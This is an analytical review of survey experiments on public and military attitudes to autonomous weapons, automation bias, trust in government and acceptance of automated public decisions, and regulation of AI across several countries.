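Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann tested whether scenarios about terrorists make Americans unusually tolerant of any weapon. Their experiment, reported in *Mind over Metal*, was run in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the rest.

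The centre's summary gives only the direction of these results, so the risk may have mattered less than in the American study. But the pattern suggests that the factors that change people's support for the weapons vary less between countries than the level of support does. How countries rank by support may also depend on the question. In the Ipsos poll, 36% of Brazilians supported autonomous weapons, compared with 32% of Chinese respondents.

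A Japanese experiment is harder to reconcile with the American one. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, expected people to be less willing to use fully autonomous weapons than remote-controlled ones. They found no significant preference for remote control, and the trend was towards fully autonomous weapons. Civilian casualties had a strong effect on people's answers.

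Differences in method may explain some of this. The Japanese scenarios described how an operation turned out, so respondents had less need to guess whether the software would make mistakes. The American study also made people choose between two drones. That format counts a slight preference for the pilot the same as a strong one, so a mild preference shared by nearly everyone produces a lopsided result. If the aversion is mild, people reading about a single operation might hardly notice who picked the target. Japan's history and politics could matter too, and only an identical experiment in both countries could separate these explanations.

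Fear of rivals also weakens opposition to lethal autonomous weapons. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, support for the weapons rose among people who learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Earlier polls that mentioned adversaries also found higher support. But perceived competition didn't reduce support for international cooperation to limit the weapons. Respondents may have wanted both to keep up with other countries and to stop the race, which would be consistent if they thought it dangerous to give up the weapons alone.

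The best evidence that people care about more than results comes from research on weapons in general. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) describes an American conjoint experiment that varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness of a strike. Casualties had the most influence, but respondents also relied heavily on fixed views about types of weapon, even when other details of the strike changed. If people come to hold such views about "killer robots", accurate software might not be enough to make these weapons acceptable. It mostly was enough in the 2022 drone experiment, perhaps because autonomous weapons were still too new for most people to have fixed views about them.

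### Whether the approver would catch a mistake

If people want a human mainly to prevent mistakes, their preference makes sense only if the human would notice when the machine is wrong. Some approvers miss errors because of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's recommendation when their own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because an automated system misidentified the aircraft and the crews' established practice was to rely on its settings.

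Approvers can also be too sceptical of an algorithm, preferring a human's judgement even when the algorithm performs as well or better. This is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

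*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, use such advice. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by checking the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail against a guide. They had five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

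In most of the real rounds, participants received a recommendation from a "team member" after answering, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time when they could. With other characteristics held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time after advice from AI, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. An approver who has used a chatbot a few times might therefore be more easily swayed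 by an AI system's advice than someone who has never used one.

However, switching answers isn't necessarily automation bias, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is willing to follow AI than of who follows it too much.

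### Cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

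| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to a right answer on AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to approving strikes, because it covers only the cases where the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI. If an AI system made 100 bad recommendations of this kind, the cadets would accept about 8 and the young civilians about 18. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it wasn't (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the matched public (11.7% and 11.4%).

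Kahn and colleagues admit that they can't prove military training explains the cadets' advantage over the civilians. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, so they needed advice less. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove their advantage, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets may also have tried harder, since they expect to depend on such systems in combat. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot, so nationality and date could also explain some of the gap.

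The figures for algorithm aversion are probably far too high. Each of the 702 civilians completed five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in about 45% of rounds, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with AI advice, close to the published total of 1,592. If the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, the total should have been much smaller. The table therefore seems to include rounds where the two agreed from the start. A cadet who got the right answer, received matching advice from the algorithm and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. These numbers don't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

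The same problem affects the comparison of automation bias, but here it probably makes civilians look less biased. Participants whose first answer was wrong could not switch to that answer when the AI also gave it. Civilians made more mistakes at first, so they had fewer chances to be misled.

Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior officers' decisions, not the operator's bias. Requiring human approval would then add little, however well trained the operator is.

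### What senior officers trust

Officers at America's war colleges are much closer than cadets to jobs in which they might approve strikes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55, who were surveyed in October 2023. They read about a large war against an equally strong enemy, in which the US Army used a new AI technology. Lushenko varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, who regulated it, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died.

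The officers rated their trust in each version on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The marginal means here are therefore average trust scores, not the share of times officers chose an option.

Officers trusted AI most when humans and software shared control (0.68) and less when it was fully autonomous (0.59). They also trusted it less when humans operated it manually, so more human control did not always mean more trust. One officer wrote, "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was a strike. These results fit the opposition Carpenter found among troops ten years earlier and are much better evidence for it.

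But results mattered more to the officers than control. Their average trust fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths and rose to 0.70 when it was most precise. They resemble the civilians who stopped preferring the human pilot once he became the riskier choice. The officers' written comments suggest that control and accuracy can substitute for each other. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable.

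International regulation also raised the officers' trust, by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under US regulation, a difference that was not significant, so the officers seem to have wanted some regulation without minding much where it came from. But regulators set rules, and none of the scenarios specified who would approve a particular use of the system.

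Lushenko also reports that officers who endorse congressional approval of military AI had higher trust, by 0.14, than officers who don't, but the statistical evidence is weak (p < 0.10). He did not vary congressional approval in the scenarios, and the two groups may differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that approval by Congress would make an officer trust a system more.

Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers read about a technology that an army uses in battle. He argues that their attitudes probably carry over from battlefield decisions to strategic ones. This is plausible for their attitudes to precision but less so for their attitudes to control, because a president deciding whether to go to war has more time to question a recommendation than an officer whose unit is under attack.

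### Which human?

None of these experiments varied the rank, office or independence of the human in control. In the drone experiments, the human who picks the target is a pilot, who normally ranks well below anyone a reformer would propose as an authoriser. In the aircraft task, participants approved the advice themselves. The officers in Lushenko's study were told how much control humans had but not which humans had it, and the nine-country survey by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch did not specify who the human in the loop was either.

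Different approvers would make different mistakes. A pilot watches the target on a screen and has seconds to compare it with what the software reports. A judge might have two days, but would probably see a written file. If an AI system had drafted that file, she would have little to check it against. Her independence from the army would protect her from pressure to say yes, but not from automation bias. The cadets matched shapes against a guide, so their results can't be used to predict how well a judge would do.

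A small change to the drone experiment could show whether people value independent approval for its own sake. The software would recommend the target in every version. Respondents would read how often an officer and a judge had each approved strikes on the wrong people, then choose which of them should approve the target. If most chose whoever made fewer mistakes, as they did with pilots and programs, a drone court's popularity would depend on its record. If most chose the judge even when her record was slightly worse, they would be more committed to independent approval than most Americans in the 2022 experiment were to human control.

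## Trust in the decision-maker and acceptance of automated public decisions

Someone who objects when the police use software to predict burglaries may distrust the software or the police. The American drone experiment couldn't separate these two kinds of distrust, because the same commander would have used either drone. Welfare offices, councils, police forces and courts are better places to study this, since most people have dealt with some of them and trust them to different degrees.

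A link between trust and acceptance could have three explanations. People may accept more decisions from a body they trust, whether an official or a computer makes them. Trust may matter more when a computer decides, because people can't see how the software works and have to rely on their opinion of whoever runs it. Or acceptance may increase trust. For example, a woman who gets the parking permit she applied for may be pleased with the council's new software and trust the council more as a result.

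If trust matters more for automated decisions than for human ones, a distrusted police force should be among the last to automate. If it matters equally for both, distrust is no special reason to keep officers in charge. If people trust a government mainly because they like its decisions, improving its reputation first won't make them much more willing to accept automated decisions.

### What each claim predicts

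Here are invented percentages of people who would accept an agency's decision to refuse someone a benefit.

| | Trust matters equally: official decides | Trust matters equally: computer decides | Trust matters more for computers: official decides | Trust matters more for computers: computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted agency | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Distrusted agency | 50% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
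| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |

The two patterns differ only in how people react when a distrusted agency uses a computer (40% or 20%). A researcher who asks only about automated decisions can't tell which pattern she has found, because she doesn't know how large the gap would be if an official decided.

She also can't tell whether trust came first. Suppose 100 people apply for parking permits and the council's software approves 50 at random. Afterwards, 80% of the people approved say they trust the council, and 80% accept the software. Among those refused, both figures are 20%. Within each group, people who trust the council are no more likely to accept the software than people who don't.

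A survey of all 100 people would nevertheless find a correlation between trust and acceptance. Of the 50 who trust the council, 40 have permits and 10 do not. Thirty-two of those with permits accept the software, as do 2 of those without, for a total of 34, or 68%. Among the 50 who distrust the council, only 16 accept the software, or 32%. Trust would appear to make people accept the software, even though the permits caused both the trust and the acceptance.

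Asking about trust first, as Braman did with opinions of Obama, avoids this mistake. But a person's earlier dealings with the council may still have shaped both answers, and only random assignment can rule out such explanations. Researchers can't randomly make people trust their real council, but they can describe two invented councils with different records. Those records could also change people's assumptions about accuracy, as a court's approval could with a strike, so it would be better to state the same error rate for both councils and vary whether they try to help applicants. Research on trust in government suggests this would work, since people's trust depends most on whether they think the government acts in citizens' interests, and less on its competence.

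Surveys in Britain and Japan have found that people who trust their government are consistently more willing to accept AI in public administration, but such surveys can't show whether the trust or the acceptance came first. Hardly any research tests this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 12.4% used survey experiments. The studies used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, but only about a tenth of them focused on it.

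### Predictive policing in Germany

*Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022) is one of the better studies of trust in the deploying body. The researchers surveyed 2,661 members of a German online panel, randomly assigning each to read about one of two real applications. One was software that predicts where burglaries are likely, so that the police can watch those areas more closely. The other was software that predicts who will get skin cancer, so that doctors can screen them more often. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for using such systems was 0.62 for policing and 0.66 for skin cancer.

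The researchers measured people's existing trust and did not vary it experimentally. In the policing group, they averaged trust in parliament, the judicial system, the police and the public administration, so the measure covers much more than the body deploying the AI. After adjusting for age, education, fear of technology and other characteristics, they found support 0.11 to 0.12 higher among people with the highest possible trust than among those with the lowest. In the skin cancer group, where the trust questions were about doctors, hospitals and the health authorities, the difference was 0.15 to 0.17.

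Wenzelburger and colleagues assigned respondents to see examples of software that caught either 5% to 15% or 85% to 95% of burglaries or cancers. The higher performance raised support by only about 0.03. They conclude that performance affects acceptance much less than trust does.

That comparison exaggerates the importance of trust because it compares the most and least trusting people possible, and few people are at either extreme. Trust scores in the policing group had a standard deviation of 0.23, so support for the software would be only about 0.12 × 0.23 = 0.028 higher for someone one standard deviation above the average than for the average person. The same calculation for skin cancer gives 0.034. A difference of one standard deviation in trust is thus associated with about as much extra support as an increase in the share of burglaries the software catches from one in ten to nine in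 ten.

The experiment probably also understated how much people care about performance. The researchers did not ask respondents to think about it, and the questions on support were about algorithms in policing generally, so someone who saw an example of a useless algorithm could still favour using a better one.

Fear of technology predicted support for the policing software far more strongly than trust did. Support was about 0.6 lower among the most fearful respondents than among the least fearful. Similarly, in the nine-country survey of military AI, people's general view of AI was the best predictor of support.

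These results fit the claim that people accept more from bodies they trust, but they don't show whether trust matters more for automated decisions than for human ones, because no respondent read about a police officer predicting burglaries without software. Respondents also answered the trust questions after seeing the examples, so people who liked the software may have reported more trust in the police for that reason.

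### Accuracy, appeals and human involvement

Accuracy matters a great deal to people when researchers tell them about it directly. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents compared five pairs of systems that the Home Office might use to decide on work visas, then five pairs that a local council might use for parking permits. Half the respondents read that permits depended on the applicant's location, which left officials little discretion, and the other half read that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot.

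The table shows how much a change in one feature altered the chance that respondents chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants can no longer appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
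| A private company, not the government, develops the algorithm | −5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Details of the algorithm are no longer available | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials' share of the decision rises from 0% to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and cost mattered most and human involvement least. The right to appeal mattered several times as much as human involvement and, where officials had a lot of discretion, about as much as accuracy.

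Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's faults, but found little evidence that it did. For instance, if respondents saw human involvement as a substitute for an appeal, losing the appeal should have bothered them less when officials made more of the decision, but in nearly every comparison it bothered them just as much.

One reason for the small effect of human involvement may be that an administrator processed the application in every system, even when the algorithm made "100% of the decision", so respondents could not choose or reject full automation. It is also unclear what it means for an official to make 75% of a decision. It could mean that she decides three cases in four herself, or that she looks at every case and gives the software's view a quarter of the weight. Neither is the same as approving or rejecting a recommendation,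 so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would value a human authoriser.

An appeal is easier to understand, and many respondents probably assumed that a human would hear it. If so, they cared more about being able to reach a human after a bad decision than about having one involved in every decision. Nobody can appeal after an air strike, so any challenge to the recommendation has to come before the approval.

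The experiment did not vary or analyse trust in the body using the system. In every pair, the same body ran both systems, either the Home Office or a council. The closest thing the researchers varied was who developed the algorithm. Respondents were less likely to choose a visa system if a private company had developed it, but about as likely to choose one developed by a university as one developed by the Home Office. They may have distrusted companies' motives, since the descriptions already gave the cost and accuracy. But people can feel differently about the company that sells a system and the agency that uses it.

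### Promises from the government

Governments often try to win support for an AI project by publicising its safeguards. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* (Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest) reports two experiments in Belgium that tested whether this works. All respondents read about three federal projects: software that spots potholes, software that predicts which tax returns are fraudulent, and a system that tracks crowds at events through people's phones. They also read that independent experts had raised concerns about privacy and data security.

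The researchers then randomly added different promises. In the first experiment, the promise was that lawyers would supervise the projects, that the government would be able to explain every decision, or that it would limit the data it used. In the second, it was that officials would check each project for discrimination, that a tamper-proof record would log everyone who looked at the data, or that humans would review the results. The last promise came close to describing an authoriser, because civil servants who understood AI would thoroughly evaluate the computer's output before anyone took a final decision.

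None of these promises made much difference to how far people trusted or supported the projects. Their existing attitudes predicted both far better. People who worried about privacy were less trusting, less supportive and less willing to give the government their data. Those who trusted the government were consistently more willing to give it their data, but Kleizen and colleagues measured this trust rather than assigning it, so the result doesn't show that trust caused the willingness.

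The result for human review is surprising because polls find that large majorities want a human to approve military uses of AI. But the original description of the tax project already included human inspectors investigating suspicious returns, so the promise of human review may have added little to what people already assumed. Most people also don't care whether an official approves a decision about a pothole.

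The promises may also have had little effect because they came from the government. Someone who thinks the government lies about privacy has no reason to believe its privacy promises. One respondent called privacy "the magic word government uses when it suits them". If distrust is the reason, the promises should have worked better among people who already trusted the government, and the small average effect could hide that difference. The same promise from a court or an independent auditor might also work better, but these experiments tested only promises from the government.

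People's experiences also shape their views, so a short paragraph may do little to change them. Another respondent described losing benefits after a computer swapped one of their dates with their mother's. Similarly, Kleizen and colleagues found that the campaign groups they interviewed judged new projects mainly by past scandals and paid little attention to each project's safeguards.

### Advice from a machine, decisions by a person

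People show a clearer preference for humans when studies ask more simply whether AI should assist or replace officials. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) used experiments in a national US survey to study decisions in areas such as policing, criminal sentencing and welfare. People were more willing to accept automated systems designed to assist human decision-makers. Three British studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide by itself.

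This is consistent with earlier work, including *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019), which reports a series of experiments on algorithms like those that help courts predict whether an offender will reoffend. Wenzelburger and colleagues cite the published version as evidence that full automation reduces trust and that acceptance depends partly on the developer's reputation. The developer's reputation is also different from trust in the body that deploys the algorithm, since a court may buy its risk scores from a little-known company.

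Some experiments on predicting reoffending measure trust by what people do with advice. A participant estimates the chance that an offender will commit another crime, gets advice, and can then change her estimate. The usual measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Researchers can measure how much people rely on an algorithm by how far they move their own estimates toward its advice. If a person's first estimate is 40%, the algorithm's is 60% and her final answer is 55%, she has moved 15 of the 20 points, so the weight she gives the advice is 0.75. By measures like this, people often follow algorithms at least as much as they follow other advisers, although some studies find that people avoid algorithms. But someone who uses an algorithm to improve her own guess may still not want a judge to use it when sentencing her brother. Her brother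 can't ignore the judge's decision the way she can ignore advice that looks wrong.

Assurances about human control can also raise trust without improving decisions. Aoki's 2021 research suggests that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. But Green surveyed human oversight policies in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. If he is right, the assurance leads some people to trust systems they shouldn't.

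Officials may want to use software to avoid responsibility. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, observe that public decision-makers adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. A judge who approves whatever the software recommends and then cites the recommendation as justification is neither checking the decision nor answering for it. People who prefer "AI that assists" presumably imagine a judge who takes a more active role.

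### When distrust makes people prefer a computer

People who distrust an agency might distrust its computers less than its staff. For example, someone who thinks that welfare officers are prejudiced may prefer a computer because it takes the decision away from the officers. The claim that trust matters more for automated decisions relies on the opposite assumption, that people who distrust an agency will distrust its computers even more.

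According to Wenzelburger and colleagues, Miller and Keiser found in 2021 that people who had experienced discrimination preferred algorithmic decisions because they expected them to be fairer. The Belgian experiments seem to contradict this, since people who felt discriminated against trusted and supported the government's AI projects less.

The two results may be compatible, because the Belgian respondents judged AI projects without comparing them with human officials. Suppose 60% of people who have not experienced discrimination would accept a decision from an official, and the same share would accept one from an AI system. Among people who have experienced it, 25% would accept a decision from an official and 40% would accept one from an AI system. The second group is less accepting of AI than the first group, but still prefers it to an official. Trust would then matter less for automated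 decisions, where the groups differ by 20 points, than for human ones, where they differ by 35.

The British parking results point weakly in the same direction. Where officials had little discretion, respondents chose systems with the most human involvement slightly more often. Where officials had a lot of discretion, Horvath and colleagues report that respondents preferred to limit the human share to 25%. Respondents may have worried that officials would play favourites. But the advantage of a 25% share was only four points and significant only at the 10% level, so it could easily be due to chance.

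None of these studies compares human and automated decisions at different levels of trust in the agency, as the invented table does, so it is still unclear whether distrust makes people more or less willing to accept a computer's decision. The answer may depend on why people distrust the agency. A computer could reassure people who think an agency's staff are biased, but not those who think its leaders are, because the leaders choose the software.

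### Whether good results create trust

Researchers have found it easier to study the reverse direction, because they can randomly assign what people read about AI and then ask how much they trust the government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this with 1,201 people in the UK. Each person read three short texts in random order, one about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. For each subject, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions:

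- Officials do the work, as now.
- AI does routine tasks and brings benefits such as greater efficiency.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the government becomes dependent on it and loses its own expertise.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people may not be able to challenge its decisions.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can easily see how it reaches its decisions.

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the government was 3.21 among people who read about officials and 3.71 among those who read about AI and its benefits. So good results seem to raise trust. But the study had no version in which officials achieved the same improvements without AI, so people may have just liked the better service. One trust question also asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which was close to what respondents had just read.

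Even when the text mentioned only benefits, people's sense of having lost control over the government's decisions rose by 0.36 points, from 4.14. This is more likely to be a reaction to AI itself, because better service wouldn't normally make people feel powerless. When the text mentioned a risk, the feeling rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust in the government fell below its level among people who had read about officials. Between 66% and 71% of these readers of a risk text wanted the state to use less AI.

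Participants in the 2025 experiment cared about being able to challenge a decision, as people did in the permit experiment. They also valued efficiency but still felt they had lost something, which qualifies Horvath and colleagues' suggestion that people may judge a system's legitimacy mainly by its efficiency and accuracy. The order of the text may have affected their answers, though, because they read about the risk last, after the benefits.

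These changes in trust may not last. People answered the same trust questions three times in a survey that typically took six and a half minutes, so they were probably reacting to the text they had just read. A citizen who has waited months for a tax refund may not change her view of the government so quickly.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (2023) found that linking an institution with AI generally reduced Americans' trust in it, but slightly increased their trust in government agencies. In this experiment, Collins and Jones surveyed a nationally representative sample about the government, companies, the police and hospitals. Trust was the outcome in both experiments, so neither shows whether people who trust an institution are more willing to accept its automated decisions.

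### Fair procedures or good results

One explanation for these findings is procedural fairness, which Horvath and colleagues define as the perception that the criteria for a decision, and the way officials apply them, are appropriate, whatever the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler made the idea prominent in his research on why people obey the law. For example, a driver may accept a fine if the officer listened to him and followed the rules. Alternatively, people may judge decisions by their results, so the driver's view would depend on whether he deserved the fine or on how much it cost him. Similarly, people might value a judge's approval in the drone court for itself, or only if it led to fewer mistakes.

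In the permit experiment, accuracy and cost mattered to people, which supports the view that they judge decisions by their results. Appeals mattered too, which may be because people value fair procedure or because appeals correct mistakes. Out of 1,000 applications, an algorithm that is 80% accurate gets 200 wrong, and one that is 99% accurate gets 10 wrong. If people want appeals only to correct errors, losing the right to appeal should bother them much more when the algorithm is 80% accurate. If they want a hearing for its own sake, the loss should bother them about equally at either level of accuracy. Horvath and colleagues varied accuracy and appeals independently, so their data could be used to test this, but they published tests only of how each feature interacts with human involvement.

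Publishing details of the algorithm is more purely procedural, because it doesn't directly change anyone's decision. It had a real effect, but only of three to five points. This suggests that respondents care a little about procedure for its own sake, though some may have expected outsiders to find errors in a published algorithm.

Respondents also rated each system's fairness. Accuracy raised these ratings at least as much as the right to appeal did, and human involvement barely affected them. People seem to consider an accurate procedure fair, so the ratings don't separate their views of the procedure from their views of its results. People also call a trial unfair when it convicts an innocent man, even if the judge followed every rule.

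These studies lack evidence about people who lose out from a decision. In the permit experiment, respondents chose between systems without learning who would get a permit, and in the 2025 British experiment, the benefits were for everyone. We therefore can't tell from them how much a favourable outcome matters compared with accuracy, an appeal or human review. That comparison matters most when an agency has to refuse some people, as when schools use algorithms to allocate limited help. Johnson and Zhang (2025) studied parents' views of that situation in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*.

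A better experiment would also separate unfavourable decisions from wrong ones. Respondents could imagine applying for a benefit and read whether they got it, whether they were entitled to it, and whether an official had reviewed the computer's recommendation. Those who wrongly received the benefit should be happy with the system if they care mainly about their own results, but object to it if they care about accuracy. If human review makes people who were correctly refused more willing to accept the decision, that would be good evidence that procedural fairness matters to people, because the review did not change the result.

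## Whether preferences carry over from one use to another

Most of the studies so far covered one use of AI at a time, such as drone strikes or parking permits. Their results apply to another use, such as recommending prison terms, only if people's preferences are similar across uses. Two large surveys from the winter of 2025–26 help, because the same people answered similarly worded questions about several uses in each. One survey covered who should write the rules for AI, and the other covered which military uses are appropriate. Neither covered who should approve individual decisions, so both are indirect evidence on that question.

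### Rules for work, policing and war

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The survey company Dynata ran the experiment in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

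The table shows how much more often people chose proposals with the first feature than with the second, in percentage points.

| | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12.1 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Government over technology firms | 0.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| International over national rules | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except the 0.6-point one for the workplace. Averaged over the three uses, people chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and about 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12.5 points.

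These figures understate the preference for safety. In many pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose couldn't affect the choice. There were eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each could face seven others. Three of those seven shared its purpose and four did not. When both proposals in a pair favoured safety, one of them had to win, so safety proposals won half the time in such pairs. If *w* is the share of the other pairs that the safety proposal won, then

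56.25% = (3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × *w*)

which makes *w* about 61%. By the same calculation, a gap of 3 points means that the preferred option won about 53% of the pairs that differed on it. Three points is roughly the average gap for government over technology firms, and also for international over national rules, so people leaned only slightly towards either.

The safer proposal could win 61% of choices because a small group strongly prefers safety or because a large group mildly prefers it, so the share of people who prefer safety may not be 61%. For example, if 22% of people always chose the safer proposal and everyone else ignored safety, it would still win 61% of the time (22% plus half of 78%).

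People's preference for safety over innovation was almost the same for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Their preferences about who should set the rules varied more. They slightly preferred government to companies for policing and warfare but were evenly split for the workplace, and their preference for international rules was stronger for warfare. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept company rules at work because companies are the ones using AI there, and want international rules for war because its effects cross borders.

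### Whether "safety" means the same thing each time

Before each topic, respondents read a short text about its benefits and risks. The workplace text described AI replacing people in call centres, warehouses, translation and programming. The policing text mentioned facial recognition and worries about bias and privacy, and the warfare text mentioned attack drones and missile systems that can work with little or no human oversight. Respondents could therefore have taken "people's safety against AI harms" to mean protection from losing a job in the workplace questions, from being in a police database in the policing questions, and from being killed in the warfare questions.

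Few people dislike safety, whatever it refers to, so the word may have won votes in all three topics for different reasons. Researchers could check this by swapping "safety" for a specific rule for each use. For the workplace, the rule might require employers to retrain staff before replacing them with AI. If the preference for safety then varied much more between uses, the word would explain much of the stable 12-point gap.

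Some evidence suggests that similar considerations shape people's preferences in each use. Before judging the proposals on a topic, people said whether they expected AI in that area to affect them well or badly. In all three areas, those who expected bad effects preferred safety more strongly. Being on the political left or right made little difference. But the researchers measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the expectations may not have caused the preference, and some people may be pessimistic about AI in general, whether it is used at work, on the street or in war.

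The choices can't show whether people want regulation more for one use than for another, because respondents had to pick one proposal from each pair even if they disliked both. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Over all three uses, the least popular combination (national rules that technology firms write to promote innovation) would score about 4.5, and the most popular (international rules that governments write to protect safety) about 4.8. People mildly supported almost any regulation.

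### A preference that appeared partway through the survey

People saw the topics in random order, and the order affected their views on who should write the rules. The preference for government over technology firms was 4.0 points stronger for the second topic people saw than for the first, and 2.9 points stronger for the third than for the first. The preference averaged only 2.9 points across all three positions, so it must have been about half a point for the first topic. People therefore had almost no preference between government and companies when they started the survey.

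Respondents may have come to prefer government by thinking about it. The preference was stronger among people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, and among those with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. Both groups may have already thought about it. Alternatively, respondents may have settled on a simple rule, such as "pick the government one", to get through the remaining pairs.

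People could answer a one-question poll about government and companies differently from a survey that makes them think about several uses. The preference for safety is more dependable because it did not change significantly with the order.

Asking the same people about several uses also encourages them to be consistent. Someone who has just chosen government rules for the police may feel she should choose the same for the army. Comparing only the answers each person gave on the first topic they saw would avoid this problem when testing whether the uses differ, but it would leave only a third of the data.

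Similar averages can also hide individuals whose preferences differ between uses. Suppose that 60% of people prefer safety for policing and 60% prefer it for warfare. Each person might hold the same view on both uses. At the other extreme, only 20% might prefer safety for both, while 40% prefer it only for policing and 40% only for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg compare averages, which would be identical in these two scenarios. Their data could distinguish the scenarios to some extent, since the same people judged every use, but three pairs per topic is a crude measure of one person's view.

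### Countries differ more than uses

The next table gives the same gaps by country, averaged over the three uses. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
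| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

The preference for safety ranges from 12 to 14 points across uses and from 1 to 22 points across countries. On this question, British views about AI in policing predict British views about AI in war better than they predict Chinese views about AI in policing.

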